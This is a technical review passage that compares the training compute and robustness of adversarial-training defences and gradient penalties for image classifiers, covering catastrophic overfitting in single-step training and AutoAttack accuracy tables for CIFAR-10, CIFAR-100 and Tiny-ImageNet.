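Isometry, the gradient penalties and the other low-compute defences all avoid the repeated attack steps of PGD training. Adversarial training can also avoid them by taking only one attack step per update. A low-compute defence therefore has to use less compute than single-step adversarial training, and most of the penalties don't.

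### Counting passes

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count an ordinary update as 2 passes, one forward and one backward. Their gradient penalty takes 5 passes because it uses double backpropagation, and three-step PGD training takes 8. The training times they measured match these counts. On eight V100 GPUs, Swin-B took 0.749 seconds per batch with ordinary training, 1.848 with the penalty and 2.943 with three-step PGD.

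They give no figure for single-step adversarial training. By the same rule, it takes 4 passes, 2 for the attack and 2 for the update, and interpolating between their times gives about 1.48 seconds per batch. Both numbers are calculated rather than measured. If they are right, the gradient penalty takes about 25% longer than single-step adversarial training and is faster only than adversarial training with two or more attack steps.

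The table lists the other defences on the same scale. An asterisk marks an unpublished count that follows from the same rule. The times come from different networks and machines, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Training | Passes per update | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty on inverse probabilities | 2* | – |
| Distillation | 4* (2 for each network) | – |
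| Single-step adversarial training | 4* | 1.4 (MNIST) |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 (Swin-B) |
| Jacobian penalty, one projection | 5* | 1.3 (MNIST), 2 (ResNet-18) |
| Johnson and Rim's penalty | – | 2.4 (MNIST) |
| Three-step PGD | 8 | 3.9 (Swin-B) |
| Partial isometry | – | almost 6 (MNIST) |
| Ten-step PGD | 22* | 6.0 (MNIST) |

The penalty on inverse probabilities adds almost no computation because it uses only outputs the network has already computed. Distillation takes as much computation as single-step adversarial training if the teacher and student train equally long. A Jacobian penalty with one random projection requires the same passes as a loss-gradient penalty, because the only difference is that the first backpropagation starts from a random mix of logits instead of the loss.

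Partial isometry requires the most computation of these defences, because it needs nine rows of the Jacobian for every picture. Shi-Garrier and colleagues report that their implementation trained almost six times slower than ordinary training on MNIST. This was faster than their ten-step PGD training, but takes roughly three or four times as long as training with a single-step attack. They suggest that an approximation requiring less computation could reduce the time.

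Johnson and Rim timed their method against PGD on one machine. An epoch of PGD training with K steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, and an epoch with their penalty took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps. A single-step epoch took 7.8 seconds, and they acknowledge that single-step methods remain faster. Their code could be faster, because it computes each layer's correction separately when a single sweep through the network could compute them all. But the forward computation grows with the number of layers, so a deep network would lose some of the saving.

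In their timings, an attack step added only half the time of an ordinary epoch on their small network, but about the same time as an ordinary update on Swin-B. Fixed work such as loading the data probably takes a larger share of the time in a small network. Pass counts are therefore a better guide to training time for large networks, where training time matters most.

Counting passes also leaves out memory use. Double backpropagation must keep the first gradient computation in memory until the second has used it, whereas PGD can discard each attack step's intermediate results before the next step. A penalty may therefore require a smaller batch on the same hardware, although papers on these penalties rarely report memory use.

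### Free and fast adversarial training

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues proposed the first widely used shortcut in *Adversarial training for free!* (2019). One backward pass can give the derivatives with respect to both the weights and the pixels, and ordinary PGD training throws one of the two away at every pass. Free adversarial training uses both:

1. Take a batch and add the current perturbation δ.
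2. Run one forward and one backward pass.
3. Update the weights with one set of derivatives, and take a sign step on δ with the other.
4. Clip δ to the budget, and repeat on the same batch several times before moving on.

If each batch appears eight times in a row, training runs for an eighth as many epochs, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. However, each perturbation is one update out of date.

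*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) introduced fast adversarial training, which returns to FGSM but starts from a random point. It draws a random δ inside the l-infinity budget, takes one sign step slightly longer than the budget, clips the result to the budget and trains on it. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a pixel that starts at +3/255 and moves down ends at −7/255, while one that starts at −3/255 is clipped to −8/255. Plain FGSM would have moved both to −8/255. A learning rate that rises and then falls shortens the training further.

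### How catastrophic overfitting unfolds

The random start makes collapse less likely in single-step training but does not rule it out. To study collapse, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training with more frequent checkpoints. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

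The training loss did not predict the collapse. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The loss therefore did almost nothing to steer gradient descent back towards the robust weights. The only early sign was that the cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

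Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with FGSM perturbations of many sizes, including negative ones, which point against the gradient. Accuracy was high at 6/255 and −2/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255. The network had learned to get the label right at the end of the training attack's fixed step, but adversarial examples lay elsewhere along the same line. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting.

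Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which are attacked images that fail to mislead the network and can even have a lower loss than the clean images. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. With random starts and a perturbation size of 16/255, the collapse came in the ninth epoch.

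A weak test can miss all this. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy rose to 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255 each. Those steps can move a pixel at most 6/255 from its value at the start of the attack, and 6/255 is one of the perturbation sizes at which Teymourian's group found high accuracy.

### Gradient alignment and local linearity

If the loss is linear within the budget, its gradient is the same everywhere and one step finds the worst perturbation. Two repairs therefore push the loss towards linearity. Gradient alignment, or GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds the penalty

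1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation within the l-infinity budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. It differentiates a gradient with respect to the weights, so it needs double backpropagation in addition to the attack. By the same counting rule it must cost more than the plain gradient penalty's 5 passes, which gives up much of the saving that single-step training was meant to bring.

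Efficient local linearity regularisation (ELLE), introduced by Abad Rocamora and colleagues in 2024, avoids the second derivative. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a point c on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at c and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at a and b. If the losses at a and b are 0.2 and 0.4, and c is halfway between them with a loss of 0.9, the interpolated value is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.36. ELLE needs extra evaluations of the loss but, unlike Qin and colleagues' method, no search.

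Other repairs change the attack and add almost no computation. N-FGSM uses larger random noise and leaves out the clipping. *SORA*, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, sets the step size from two gradients that training computes anyway, g before the attack step and g′ after it:

step = 0.02 / (1 − v), where v is a running average of sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

The step can be at most twice the budget, and it reaches that limit when the loss is linear (v = 1). At v = 0.5 the step is 0.04, or about 10/255, and at v = 0 it is about 5/255. Each pixel value then moves by a random fraction of the step, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed size. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* instead adjusts the norm of the one-step attack to how strongly the gradient concentrates on a few pixels, and reports no collapse at 8/255 in the settings it tested.

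### How robust single-step training is now

Pan compares these methods using results from a benchmark that Pan and Yao released in 2026, which used residual networks and 100 epochs of training for every method. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
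|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 21.76 | 13.51 |
| Fast (random start) | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 | 18.81 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 | 20.47 |

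Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under PGD, usually one from before the collapse. The large spread for ELLE on CIFAR-10 suggests that some of its runs failed despite this selection. Gradient alignment does no better than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet, so its extra passes bring little benefit here.

Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points. It also adds two terms that keep the logits of clean and attacked pictures close together. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest simpler single-step methods and about 2 for PGD. On CIFAR-10, the method matches PGD with averaged weights, which is the fair comparison because averaging alone adds six points to PGD. These are Pan's own results from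 three or four runs per dataset. Pan notes that four CIFAR-10 runs without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

For CIFAR-10 at the usual l-infinity budget, single-step training is the better choice. It needs less compute than a gradient penalty and keeps around 48% to 50% accuracy under attack, while the penalty kept 39.60% on a small residual network. The architectures differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

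Comparable l2 results for single-step training seem to be missing. Collapses may be less common under l2, since the usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 leaves much less room for curvature than the l-infinity one. Johnson and Rim's baselines also suggest that training with short l2 attacks gives most of the benefit of training with longer ones. On MNIST, at an l2 budget of about 1.4, three-step PGD training kept 72.5% accuracy and forty-step training kept 76.0%. These results may not carry over to single-step training or to datasets harder than MNIST.

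### Tuning and failed runs

A defence with fast updates can still take a lot of compute if the user needs many runs to find settings that work. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM kept only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and a method based on Lin's analysis kept 1.89%, while SORA kept 35.54%. When they searched for better settings for the older methods, they either found none that worked on PathMNIST or found ones that lowered accuracy on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. ELLE stayed robust on PathMNIST but needed substantially more time or memory. SORA used the same settings throughout, though its developers ran the comparison.

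Pan's method has the same weakness as the older ones. Setting one of its terms to the strength that works on CIFAR-10 reduces robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.2%. Without the resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. If half of all runs fail and the user repeats each failed run from the start, a success takes two runs on average, so a 4-pass method takes as much compute as three-step PGD.

Penalties need tuning too. With fixed settings, Johnson and Rim's penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points. They therefore rescaled it at every update and kept the best of 25 random initialisations. Repeating that search would take more computation than one 40-step PGD training run with the same number of epochs.

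### When a penalty is still worth its price

The case for a penalty is strongest for a large pre-trained network with smooth activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a trained Swin-B, which let them train for 100 epochs instead of 300 and cut a run from about three weeks to one. PGD training can also start from a trained network. So can single-step training, but plain FGSM training fails without a random start, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the penalty needs no such safeguard. Someone who can do only one run may reasonably accept 25% more compute to avoid the risk of a collapse. Their comparison on Swin-B did not include SORA or N-FGSM, so it is an open question whether those methods would be just as reliable there.

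At l-infinity budgets of up to 2/255, the penalty needs over a third less computation than three-step PGD, and its robust accuracy is only about a point lower. Single-step training should also do well at these budgets, because the loss is closer to linear over a short distance. The penalty's remaining advantage is that its training uses no attack that the network could learn to defeat without becoming robust, so there is no need to monitor for a collapse in robust accuracy.

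If the attacker's norm is unknown, the compute comparison shifts in the penalty's favour. Training on single-step attacks in both l2 and l-infinity takes at least 6 passes per update, 2 for each attack and 2 for the weights. A penalty on both the l1 and l2 norms of the loss gradient would still take about 5, because both norms come from the same gradient. This comparison covers only compute. The ImageNet penalty has no AutoAttack result under l2, and a combined penalty would need testing against strong attacks in both norms before anyone could rely on it.
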